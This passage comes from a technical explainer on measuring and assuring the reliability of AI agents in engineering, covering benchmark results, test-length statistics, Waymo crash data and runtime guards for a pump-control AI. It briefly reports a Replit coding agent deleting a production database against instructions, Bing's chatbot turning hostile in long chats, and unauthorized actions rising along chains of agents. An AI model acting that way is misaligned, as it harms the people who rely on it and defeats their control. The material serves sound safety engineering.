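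| Overall reliability | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

The newer model is better calibrated, breaks fewer rules, and handles reworded instructions better. But its confidence is less useful for identifying its failures on GAIA, and almost useless for identifying them on τ-bench. An operator who checked only its least confident answers on τ-bench would catch few more errors than by checking the same number at random.

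A model can be much more consistent on one benchmark than on another. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA. The model's outcome consistency on GAIA is 0.60. With five runs, each task can score only 1, 0.36 or 0.04, so a mean of 0.60 implies that the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others for between about 42% and 63% of the tasks. According to Princeton, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor.

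An agent can also be consistent because it keeps failing. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent, at 12.9%, has the same outcome consistency score (0.84) as Gemini 3.5 Flash. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task. Most agents took similar types of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right.

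An earlier draft of the study had lower consistency figures. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about that draft, gave a range of 30% to 75%. The original formula mistakenly scored a task as zero unless all five runs agreed, so those figures are in effect the share of tasks with unanimous results. With the corrected formula, the scores averaged over both benchmarks range from 0.55 to 0.87.

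Even the corrected formula scores an agent too high on average when there are few runs, because a few results can agree by luck. With *K* runs, the expected score is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. In a five-run test, Agent B would average about 0.49 instead of its true 0.36, and an agent that succeeded half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0. An engineer comparing two systems should therefore use the same number of runs for both.

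Most agents scored close to 1 for robustness to faults and to changes in the environment. Few faults reached the agents, so the fault score is weak evidence that they would cope with a badly failing tool. Prompt robustness varied more, from 0.66 to 1.00 on GAIA. Rewording prompts hurt performance less on τ-bench, perhaps because a customer service agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead an agent to run a different web search. This supports giving an engineering AI a fixed input form instead of free text wherever the job allows.

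On safety, the newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench than the older ones. The most common violation was a wrong amount of money, such as an incorrect charge or refund. The severity scores are less informative. On GAIA, every agent complied with the rules in at least 98% of tasks, so each agent's severity score is based on only a few cases. The scores also depend on how errors are weighted. The judge's instructions describe an exposure of personal data as "high" severity, but the scoring converts most errors in that band to "medium", with a weight of 0.5.

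Whether these gains are small depends partly on the scale. A rise of 0.10 in the reliability score and a rise of 33 percentage points in accuracy are in different units. In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues concede that reliability may be improving more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly, and that a straight-line projection puts agents at 100% reliability in three years. They doubt the projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. The stronger finding is that calibration and compliance clearly improved while discrimination did not improve reliably.

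### Can enough capability make reliability irrelevant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy unless a model is perfectly accurate, which current models are far from being on realistic tasks. A model that succeeded every time would also be perfectly consistent, and it could report total confidence and always be right, so some people expect better models to make separate measurement unnecessary. But two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do. A model can also score well on a benchmark and then lose accuracy when the inputs change slightly.

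In their blog post, they estimate that an agent doing high-stakes work without supervision would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. An AI that made 20 pump speed decisions a day and chose correctly 99% of the time would be wrong about once every five days. Whether that was acceptable would depend on which wrong speeds it chose. The newest model in the study came out in May 2026. Later models may be more accurate, but the argument applies to any that still make mistakes.

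The other objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be of little use, and an agent that could try only one approach might get stuck when it failed. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can change the weight of each dimension or leave some out. In engineering, variety is useful when an AI proposes alternative layouts for a pipe rack, but not when it calculates the stress in a pipe.

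A drawback of consistent failure is that it can happen in many places at once. If ten plants use the same pump controller and it always misjudges the same kind of heatwave, all ten may fail on the same afternoon. An inconsistent controller would be less likely to fail at every plant together, but its faults would be much harder to find and fix. Consistent failure is preferable only if somebody looks for the cases that cause it and keeps the AI from handling them.

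### How far the results carry over

Neither benchmark contains an engineering design or plant control task. The cleaned τ-bench set is so small that a single task makes up almost 4% of it. For each benchmark, the researchers used one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and passes on its actions. They warn that another scaffold could produce a different pattern. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which Tan and colleagues injected faults into agents' web connections and found that reliability depended on the scaffold as well as the model. A good score for a model is therefore limited evidence about an engineering product built on that model.

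Rabanser and colleagues list possible errors by the language model that judged safety among their study's weaknesses. They also say that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Citing work by Srinivasan, Pan and colleagues warn more generally that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the choice of judge.

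Rabanser and colleagues believe their metrics could have given early warning of several public failures. In one, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. This is plausible, but they matched each failure to a metric after the event, without test results from the systems involved.

### Errors over many steps

Many engineering jobs succeed only if every step is right, so the formula for getting through *n* demands without a failure also applies to a job of *n* steps. An agent that is 99% accurate at each step would complete a 70-step job with probability 0.99^70, or about 0.49.

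The calculation assumes that any error ruins the job. An agent that runs its own code, sees an error message and fixes the fault can still complete the job, so its success rate could be much higher than 49%. Errors may also cluster rather than occur independently. Suppose an agent misreads the units in 1% of jobs, gets every step of those jobs wrong and makes no mistakes in the others. Its average error rate per step is still 1%, but it completes 99% of jobs correctly.

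Long jobs can also get harder as they go on. Rabanser and colleagues report that Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023, after the system became hostile or erratic in long ones. An error rate measured over the first ten steps would understate such an agent's error rate over a whole job. Passing work between agents can also cause problems that a completion rate doesn't measure. Pan and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues in which unauthorized actions became more common as tasks passed through longer chains of agents, in some cases even as the completion rate rose.

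Assuming that errors are independent is most dangerous when one agent checks another. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. But Bhardwaj and colleagues, cited by Pan and colleagues, report that agents built on the same model tend to fail on the same cases. In the worst case, both would be wrong 10% of the time. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently.

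### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR, a research organization that measures how well AI systems work on their own, relates a model's success rate to task length, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR put the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and the 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). If the model failed at a constant rate per unit of task length, its probability of success on a task of length *t* would be

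S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where *h* is the 50% horizon. With *h* at 16 hours, success would fall to 80% at about 5 hours 9 minutes. The measured figure is about two hours shorter. METR also warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. If the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the gap is wider still.

This may be because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If the model nearly always fails certain kinds of task, however short, its success rate will drop early and then fall more slowly. Time horizons cannot confirm this, because they pool results from many tasks. A model with a given 80% horizon might resemble agent A, agent B or something in between.

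An 80% success rate is too low for most engineering uses. If the chance of failure per minute of task length were constant below the 80% point, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person up to about 8 minutes. This is an extrapolation, and the early drop in success suggests that the real figure could be lower. Someone who reads that an AI can do 16 hours of work therefore needs to know how long a task it can do at the success rate required for the job.

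### A repeat-test protocol for the pump AI

The pump engineers can adapt these methods to their own plant. Before the first run, they write down the exact configuration, the rules for deciding whether a pump speed is wrong or damaging, and the results that would mean the AI needs more work. Rabanser and colleagues also fixed their list of metrics before running any experiments, so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence which ones they chose.

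| Test | What the engineers do | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Identical repeats | Run the 200 recorded cases five times each | Cases that are right every time, sometimes and never |
| Equivalent inputs | Change the units, the order of readings or the last decimal place | Every case in which the chosen speed changes |
| Faults | Supply frozen, missing, late and drifting readings | The speed chosen, or whether the AI hands over to an operator |
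| Confidence | Have the AI report its confidence in each speed | Whether wrong speeds have lower confidence than right ones |
| Severity | Compare each wrong speed with the pump's limits | Wasted electricity, extra wear or damage |
| Whole days | Run 20 decisions in a row on a simulated plant that responds to them | Days without a wrong speed, and recovery after one |

Suppose that in the first test the AI is right in all five runs on 186 cases, in four of the five on 10 cases, and in none on the other 4. That makes 970 correct runs out of 1,000, so the accuracy is again 97%. Outcome consistency is also about 0.97. But the AI is right in all five runs on only 93% of the cases.

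The 4 steady failures probably share a cause, such as a sudden rise in load, and the engineers may be able to fix it or exclude those conditions from the AI's job. The 10 intermittent ones may lie on the border between two speeds, where either choice does little harm, but the engineers should check the speeds before assuming so. If all five runs always agree, as they may with a conventional model on fixed hardware, further identical repeats add nothing, and the engineers should test equivalent inputs instead. Whether or not the runs agree, five runs of each of 200 cases still cover only 200 situations, so they do not count as 1,000 separate demands when someone estimates a failure rate.

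In the fault test, the engineers should count only the faults that reach the AI. Pan and colleagues would treat a justified handover to a person as a success, and the plant should too, as long as an operator is free to respond. They also recommend concentrating tests on conditions where failures are more likely or more severe, such as bad weather or corrupted data. These tests show how the AI fails, but they are a poor guide to how often it will fail in ordinary service.

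The confidence test will be less conclusive because the example's 30 wrong runs come from only 14 cases, which is too few to set a threshold for calling an operator. The engineers can judge severity from the pump's known limits, so they do not need a language model to do it.

The whole-day test shows whether errors cluster. If each decision is right 97% of the time and errors are independent, about 54% of days with 20 decisions will have no wrong speeds. If many more of the simulated days are error-free, and the rest have several errors each, the engineers should look for what the bad days have in common.

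Each test needs its own pass mark, because a good average could hide a serious fault. One damaging command in any run should stop the trial until the engineers have found the cause, however well the AI did elsewhere. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend repeating tests at regular intervals to catch the effects of drift. For the pumps, a sensible time would be before each summer.

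## Calculating how much testing a reliability claim needs

The pump trial stops at the first damaging command, but a controller that completes the trial without one may have been lucky. A controller that damages a pump once in 1,000 decisions on average, ten times the owner's limit, still has an 82% chance of making 200 decisions without damaging one. To support a claim about a failure rate, a test has to be long enough that a controller with a worse rate would probably have failed during it.

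### The 3/p rule

Testers can use the formula for getting through *n* demands without a failure, (1 − p)^n, to set the length of a test. For 95% confidence, they choose *n* so that a controller exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. Conversely, *n* tests without a failure support an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate.

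The 200 recorded pump cases contained no damaging command, which supports an upper bound of about 1.5% on the rate of damaging commands, or 150 per 10,000 decisions. The owner's limit is 1 per 10,000. Supporting that limit would take about 30,000 decisions with no damaging command. At 20 decisions a day, that is 1,500 days, or just over four years.

The 95% means that a controller worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. It is not the probability that this controller meets the limit, because that also depends on how likely the controller was to meet it before the test.

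The 95% confidence level is a convention. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study of driverless cars, reports that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. At 50%, the pump test would need only about 6,900 clean decisions, but a controller exactly at the limit would pass half the time. At 99%, the test would need about 46,000.

A long test can also reject a good controller. One ten times better than the limit would have only a 74% chance of completing 30,000 decisions without a damaging command. To have a 90% chance, it would need to be about 28 times better. The owner should therefore decide before the test starts what will happen if the controller fails.

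### When the test includes failures

If one damaging command occurs, the owner can still show that the limit is met, but only with a longer record. The calculation now uses the probability of at most one failure in *n* decisions:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

For small *p*, this gives *n* of about 4.74/p. The table shows how the requirement grows for the pumps.

| Damaging commands in the record | Decisions needed for 95% confidence | Time at 20 decisions a day |
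|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 4.1 years |
| 1 | 47,000 | 6.5 years |
| 2 | 63,000 | 8.6 years |
| 3 | 78,000 | 10.6 years |

These figures apply only if the owner fixes the length of the test in advance. An owner who plans for 30,000 decisions, sees one failure and then extends the test to 47,000 has given the controller two chances to pass. A controller whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The figures also apply only if nobody repairs the controller after the failure, because a repaired controller is a different one.

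The same method also bounds the rate of ordinary errors. The AI chose a wrong speed in 6 of the 200 cases, a rate of 3%, but a controller with a true error rate of 5.8% would make 6 or fewer errors in 5% of such tests. The owner should therefore plan for an error rate of nearly 6%, which would mean more than one wrong speed a day.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Some systems have far stricter limits than the pump owner's. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), a NASA paper, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a failure probability of only 10^−9, or one in a billion, during a ten-hour mission. It would run for 10^10 hours on average before failing. Testing one copy would take about 1.14 million years to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Butler and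 Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

They also considered whether engineers could find faults, fix them and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

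Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They imagined an observer who knows only that a system has run for *t* hours without failing. Under their model of ignorance, the observer should expect only an even chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to see a billion failure-free hours. An observer who started with strong beliefs about the system could need less testing, but those beliefs would need evidence of their own. Littlewood and Strigini examined the usual sources of such evidence, such as good development practice, backup versions of the software and mathematical proof. They concluded that even in combination these fell short of what some applications required, often by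 several orders of magnitude.

Some engineers object to the whole approach because they think nobody can put a meaningful probability on a design fault, so demanding one wastes money and invites self-deception. Others accept that a rate of 10^−9 cannot be shown and conclude that regulators are right to certify systems on the quality of the development process instead. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that choosing between sets of practices still means asking which one makes accidents less frequent, which is a question about probability. They also report little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices improve the chances of success. If the calculation shows that confidence before deployment is limited, they consider that a useful result.

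Neither pair of researchers claims that testing is useless at every level of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini complain that others wrongly credit them with proposing a fixed limit of 10^−4 or 10^−5 failures per demand. What testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. The pump owner's limit is equivalent to about 8 × 10^−5 damaging commands an hour, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. Testing for four years of decisions without a damaging command would be slow but possible.

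Butler and Finelli also identify an exception that applies to the pumps. A system needs much less test time if it makes few decisions and testers can check each one quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their billion-to-one target takes more than a million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for one that handles one input a day. At the same speed, a computer could run 30,000 simulated pump decisions in 50 minutes. Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests practical, but say the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the rule for judging answers can be trusted. Even a million runs won't reveal a failure caused by a heatwave or sensor fault that the simulated plant never produces.

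### The mileage needed for driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to road vehicles. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

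Measuring the rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries require far less driving to study because they are more common, with 77 reported per 100 million miles. About 4 million miles without an injury would show that a car met that rate.

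Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a blog post, criticizes commentators for stretching this into a claim that nobody could ever test such cars. It also points out that a car needs fewer test miles if it is ten times better than a human driver instead of slightly better. A much safer car has a good chance of completing the 275 million miles without a death, while one that is only slightly safer will probably have several and need billions of miles to show its advantage. Either car still needs the first 275 million miles, unless the developer has other evidence.

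### Adding evidence from before the test

The 3/p rule does not account for what engineers knew before the test. For example, if the pumps had an interlock simple enough to verify by conventional methods, engineers would already have good reason to expect few damaging commands.

Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with test results. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which describes how likely each possible failure rate seemed before testing, and updates it with the results. Few people can justify a complete distribution, so assessors often choose a mathematically convenient one, which adds assumptions they have no evidence for. The data outweigh these assumptions when a test contains many failures, but the assumptions may largely determine the answer when it contains none.

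*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor specifies only a degree of confidence, θ, that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal, ε, which is stricter than the limit *p*, and a lower bound on the credible failure rate. The lower bound is needed because even a perfect driving program cannot prevent a tyre from bursting. Many prior distributions fit these two inputs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

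After *n* clean tests, the most pessimistic distribution assumes that the system either just meets the goal or is just worse than the limit. The confidence that it meets the limit is then

C = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

As *n* grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks faster than the first, because a system that fails more often is less likely to have a clean record.

In their main example, Zhao and colleagues take the American road death rate as the limit and a rate 100 times lower as the goal. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars meet the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that they are within the limit, a quarter of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock require. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million, so the method can require more testing than the 3/p rule as well as less.

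The formula also applies to the pumps. Suppose the goal is at most one damaging command per 100,000 decisions, ten times stricter than the owner's limit.

| Confidence beforehand that the AI and its safeguards meet the goal | Clean decisions needed | Time at 20 decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8,300 | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 33,000 | 4.5 years |
| 10% | 57,000 | 7.8 years |

An owner who was already 95% confident would need no tests. The method protects against unjustified details in the prior distribution, but not against an unjustified θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on the fraction of similar systems passing the same checks that later turned out to be free of safety faults. Few learned models have such a record, so Zhao and colleagues expect much of the prior confidence to come from simpler safety subsystems, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. A guard on the pumps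 could reduce the test burden in the same way.

The method guards against optimism in two further ways. A clean record, however long, never supports a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor offered no reason to believe one. Failures also sharply increase the amount of testing required. If the pump owner began with 90% confidence and set the floor at one damaging command per billion decisions, a single damaging command would raise the requirement from 8,300 decisions to about 123,000, or nearly 17 years. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, find the same reversal for self-driving cars. After 43 deaths, their method requires 79 billion miles to support a claim that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, compared with about 5 billion under the classical calculation.

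### How the count can mislead

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble service, that one result does not affect the next, and that the system stays the same. Each assumption could easily fail in the pump trial.

A record without failures in mild weather is little evidence about heatwaves, and even a representative sample gives weaker evidence about rare conditions than about the average. If very hot days make up 2% of the year, a representative sample of 30,000 decisions contains about 600 from those days. If none of the decisions failed, the sample supports an upper bound on the failure rate of only 1 in 200 for very hot days, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the whole year. The owner should calculate a separate bound for any condition in which failure is more likely or would have worse consequences.

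Failures may also cluster within a day. In the extreme case, all 20 decisions in a day would succeed or fail together, so 1,500 days without a failure would count as 1,500 tests instead of 30,000. The bound would then be 1 in 500, which is 20 times the owner's limit. The effective number of tests is probably between 1,500 and 30,000, and the whole-day tests on the simulated plant would help estimate it.

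*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what happens when an assessor is unsure whether results are independent. Its example is a monitor that decides whether a driverless car should continue with a planned movement. At first, clean results increase confidence in the monitor. But unless the assessor is certain that the results are independent, confidence starts to fall after some number of clean results and eventually approaches zero. This happens because an unreliable system can produce a very long clean run if easy conditions persist, so an extremely long run starts to look like evidence of easy conditions. If four years of pump logs contain no hot spells or sensor faults, the owner should ask what conditions are missing from the record.

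Software updates cause a different problem because the old version's clean record is only indirect evidence about the new one. If the supplier updates the pump AI every six months, no version makes more than about 3,650 decisions, and a clean record on one version supports a bound of about 8 failures per 10,000 decisions. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of an old record an assessor can carry over. Suppose a car has covered 69 million miles without a death, enough for the claim in their main example, and the developer then updates it. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the car needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessor had strong independent grounds for trusting the original version but has only a comparison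 for the update. How much requalification an update needs therefore depends partly on how well the supplier can show that nothing got worse.

Developers sometimes cite a falling rate of disengagements as evidence that frequent updates are making a car safer. Zhao and colleagues consider such trends useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety claims. As the driving software improves, the human driver may become more trusting and less alert, and may take over less often partly because of failing to notice danger.

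### Why failure records need detail

A record that lists failures without describing them can also mislead. The monitor in Salako and Muhammad's example can fail by stopping a safe movement or by allowing a dangerous one. They compared assessors who know which kind of failure occurred with assessors who know only the total number of failures, all using conservative Bayesian inference.

Knowing the type of each failure, and not just the total, makes no difference until a failure occurs. After one failure, an assessor who knows only the total can regain 95% confidence with a finite number of further successes, but one who knows the type may never regain it. Before the test, this assessor could not rule out that good monitors never make that kind of mistake, so seeing one is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. If earlier evidence shows that even good monitors occasionally make each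 kind of mistake, confidence can recover, but in one example this takes about 1,000 times as many successes as the total alone would suggest.

An assessor who uses a cautious method can therefore still reach an optimistic conclusion if the record leaves out something important. When the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination and using the worst. The pump engineers can avoid the problem by recording whether each damaging speed was too high or too low.

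Judging the failures may be harder than labelling them. If a monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. To tell which, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. The same problem arises with a pump AI whose commands are only logged, because nobody sees what its chosen speeds would have done to the pumps. Salako and Muhammad assume that these judgements are correct, and their failure counts are illustrative, so their results show how large the effect can be but not how often it arises in practice.

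### What Waymo's driving record supports

The American robotaxi company Waymo has one of the largest field records of any AI system that controls a machine in public. On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the table are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

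| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% fewer |

The record is long enough to support a claim about injuries, even in the category with only three crashes. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles imply, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most about 0.03 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers.

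The benefit varies with location and crash type. The rate of injury crashes was 90% lower than the human benchmark in San Francisco but 65% lower in Los Angeles. Injury crashes were 96% less frequent at intersections, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% less frequent. The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison doesn't cover freeway driving.

Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo's method, as the company describes it, has some gaps. When Waymo cannot obtain a police report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown" for serious injury. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, even if the vehicle may have contributed. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police, but that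 national estimate may not fit every city.

Waymo replies that federal rules require it to report every crash with an alleged injury and that regulators can investigate any inconsistency. It publishes the report numbers so that outsiders can repeat the analysis. It excludes crashes without contact because police records of human drivers' crashes exclude them too. The main results would also hold if the data contained sizeable errors. If five "unknown" crashes turned out to be serious, the upper bound on Waymo's rate of serious crashes would still be about a quarter of the human rate. Without any allowance for unreported human crashes, Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

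Outside checks are harder to find. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers the first 56.7 million miles, but it also takes its crashes from the reports Waymo files with the regulator. Insurance claims are a different kind of evidence, since an injured person can make a claim whatever the company reports. According to *Waymo's safety record marks a turning point for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the reinsurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer bodily injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims over 25 million miles. These results agree with the crash data, but they cover less than a tenth of the present mileage.

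The record does not yet support a similar claim about deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles, too few for a precise comparison. Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries, so the 95% reduction does not measure deaths alone. Even if none of the crashes had been fatal, the mileage through June would fall just short of the 275 million needed under the 3/p rule. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles through March, so at the pace from March to June, the fleet would have passed 275 million in July. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million.

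The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo because it includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles. Kalra and Paddock note that leaving out motorcycle deaths alone would lower the human rate and so increase the mileage needed. A drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely only if the two fall in similar proportion. The 271.3 million miles were driven over several years as the software changed, so they are weaker evidence about the current version than the same number of miles driven by that version would be.

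Kalra and Paddock's conclusion was about proving safety before release, so Waymo's record does not contradict it. Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had driven only about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015. Waymo built its much larger record by running cars without drivers on public streets, which exposed other people to whatever risk remained. A pump owner who counts live decisions towards the 30,000 takes a similar risk and needs something other than the test record to protect the pumps for the first four years.

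## Limiting what the AI may do and enforcing the limits

The four-year pump test assumes that every damaging command reaches a pump. If a separate device blocks most of them, the plant can still meet the owner's limit of one damaging command carried out per 10,000 decisions, even if the AI makes more mistakes. But engineers can build and check such a device only if they know what it has to block. So they first define the AI's job as a bounded function, with its inputs, permitted outputs and authority fixed in advance.

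"Choose a pump speed between 40% and 90% of maximum while the outdoor temperature is between −5 °C and 35 °C" is much closer to a bounded function than "Run the cooling system efficiently." Testers can cover a finite range of speeds and temperatures. However badly the model fails, the AI cannot stop a pump, because none of its outputs can do so. Operators also know in advance that the plant's existing controller will take over if the temperature leaves the permitted range, for example by reaching 38 °C.

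### Specifying the function

Engineers start by recording the units, valid range and maximum acceptable age of readings for each sensor. They then list the weather, loads and equipment states in which the AI may run. This operating envelope should be no wider than the evidence supports. If the hottest test case was 28 °C, an upper limit of 35 °C is a guess until someone tests the hotter range.

They then list the permitted outputs and the AI's authority, meaning everything its commands can change. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of constraint in its account of trials on commercial building cooling systems. A controller can guarantee an action constraint, such as a maximum pump speed, by never issuing a command that breaks it. It can only predict whether it will meet an observation constraint, such as a maximum water temperature, because the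 temperature also depends on weather and load. Checking each command is enough to enforce the speed limit, but enforcing the temperature limit also requires continuous monitoring.

Engineers can use failure mode and effects analysis to find out what could go wrong within these limits. They list the ways each part can fail, then work out the causes, effects and possible controls. Part of an analysis for the pumps might look like this.

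| Failure mode | Possible effect | Sign to check for | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A temperature sensor freezes at a low reading | The AI runs the pumps too slowly and the water overheats | The reading disagrees with a second sensor | The existing controller takes over and uses the higher reading |
| The weather is hotter than in any test | The AI chooses an unsuitable speed | The outdoor temperature exceeds 35 °C | The existing controller takes over |
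| The AI stops responding | The pumps stay at the last speed while the load changes | No new command arrives within 80 minutes | The existing controller takes over |
| A software update confuses two units | The AI requests an extreme speed | The speed is outside 40% to 90% | A limiter rejects the command |
| The AI alternates between high and low speeds | The pumps wear faster | Several large changes occur in one day | A limiter restricts the size of each change |

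Pan and colleagues add failure modes specific to AI, such as drifting input data, misplaced confidence and unsound reasoning. But nobody can list every reason a learned model might choose a bad speed, so it helps to check for effects as well as causes. A monitor that acts when the water gets too warm protects the pumps against causes that nobody thought of, as long as its own thermometer works.

The system also has to detect when it has left its envelope. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) cites ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that emphasizes detecting this and triggering a safe fallback. A hot day is easy to detect, but a heavy load on a cold day with one pump out of service is harder, because each reading is within its own range and only the combination is new. The engineers can list the combinations they have tested and treat every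 other one as outside the envelope.

The last step is to define the safe alternative. Switching the equipment off is often a poor choice, and for the cooling pumps it could be the worst one. Full speed would cool the water but might damage a pump in a different way. The existing controller is a better fallback because the plant has years of experience with it. A person could also take over or approve each command, but the protection depends on what that person can notice in time.

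### How a guard takes control

The Simplex architecture is a common way to enforce these limits. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, traces it to work by Sha in 2001. The architecture pairs a high-performance controller that has not been fully verified with a simpler, verified one, and a decision module chooses between them. This is a form of runtime assurance, which checks and limits a system while it operates. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends a runtime assurance layer because complete verification of realistic systems with learned components is still infeasible.

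The standards organization ASTM sets out a more detailed version for unmanned aircraft in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The trusted parts are an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. On the pumps, these parts would work as follows.

1. The AI proposes a speed.
2. The input manager discards impossible readings and checks that the rest are consistent. If the flow rises while the heat load stays the same, for example, the outgoing water should get cooler.
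3. The safety monitor compares the proposed speed and the state of the plant with preset thresholds.
4. The switch sends the AI's command to the pumps if everything is within the thresholds. Otherwise, it sends the command from the existing controller.
5. The monitor may return control to the AI once conditions are back within the thresholds.

The AI makes a decision only every 72 minutes, but the monitor has to check the plant continuously because the water can overheat between decisions.

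ASTM requires evidence for every trusted part, and the necessary rigour depends on how serious a failure would be. It also requires designers to calculate the guard's coverage:

coverage = (conditions that a monitor can assess) ∩ (conditions that a fallback can handle)

If the monitor works up to an outdoor temperature of 45 °C but the existing controller works only up to 40 °C, the guard covers conditions up to 40 °C. An alarm at 43 °C would be correct, but the plant would have no safe controller to switch to.

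The guard must also keep running when the AI fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee depends on the decision module and the safety controller working in every control cycle. A fault in a shared operating system could stop both. The pump guard should therefore run on its own hardware, and the engineers should regularly switch to the existing controller to confirm that it still works.

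### Leaving time to recover

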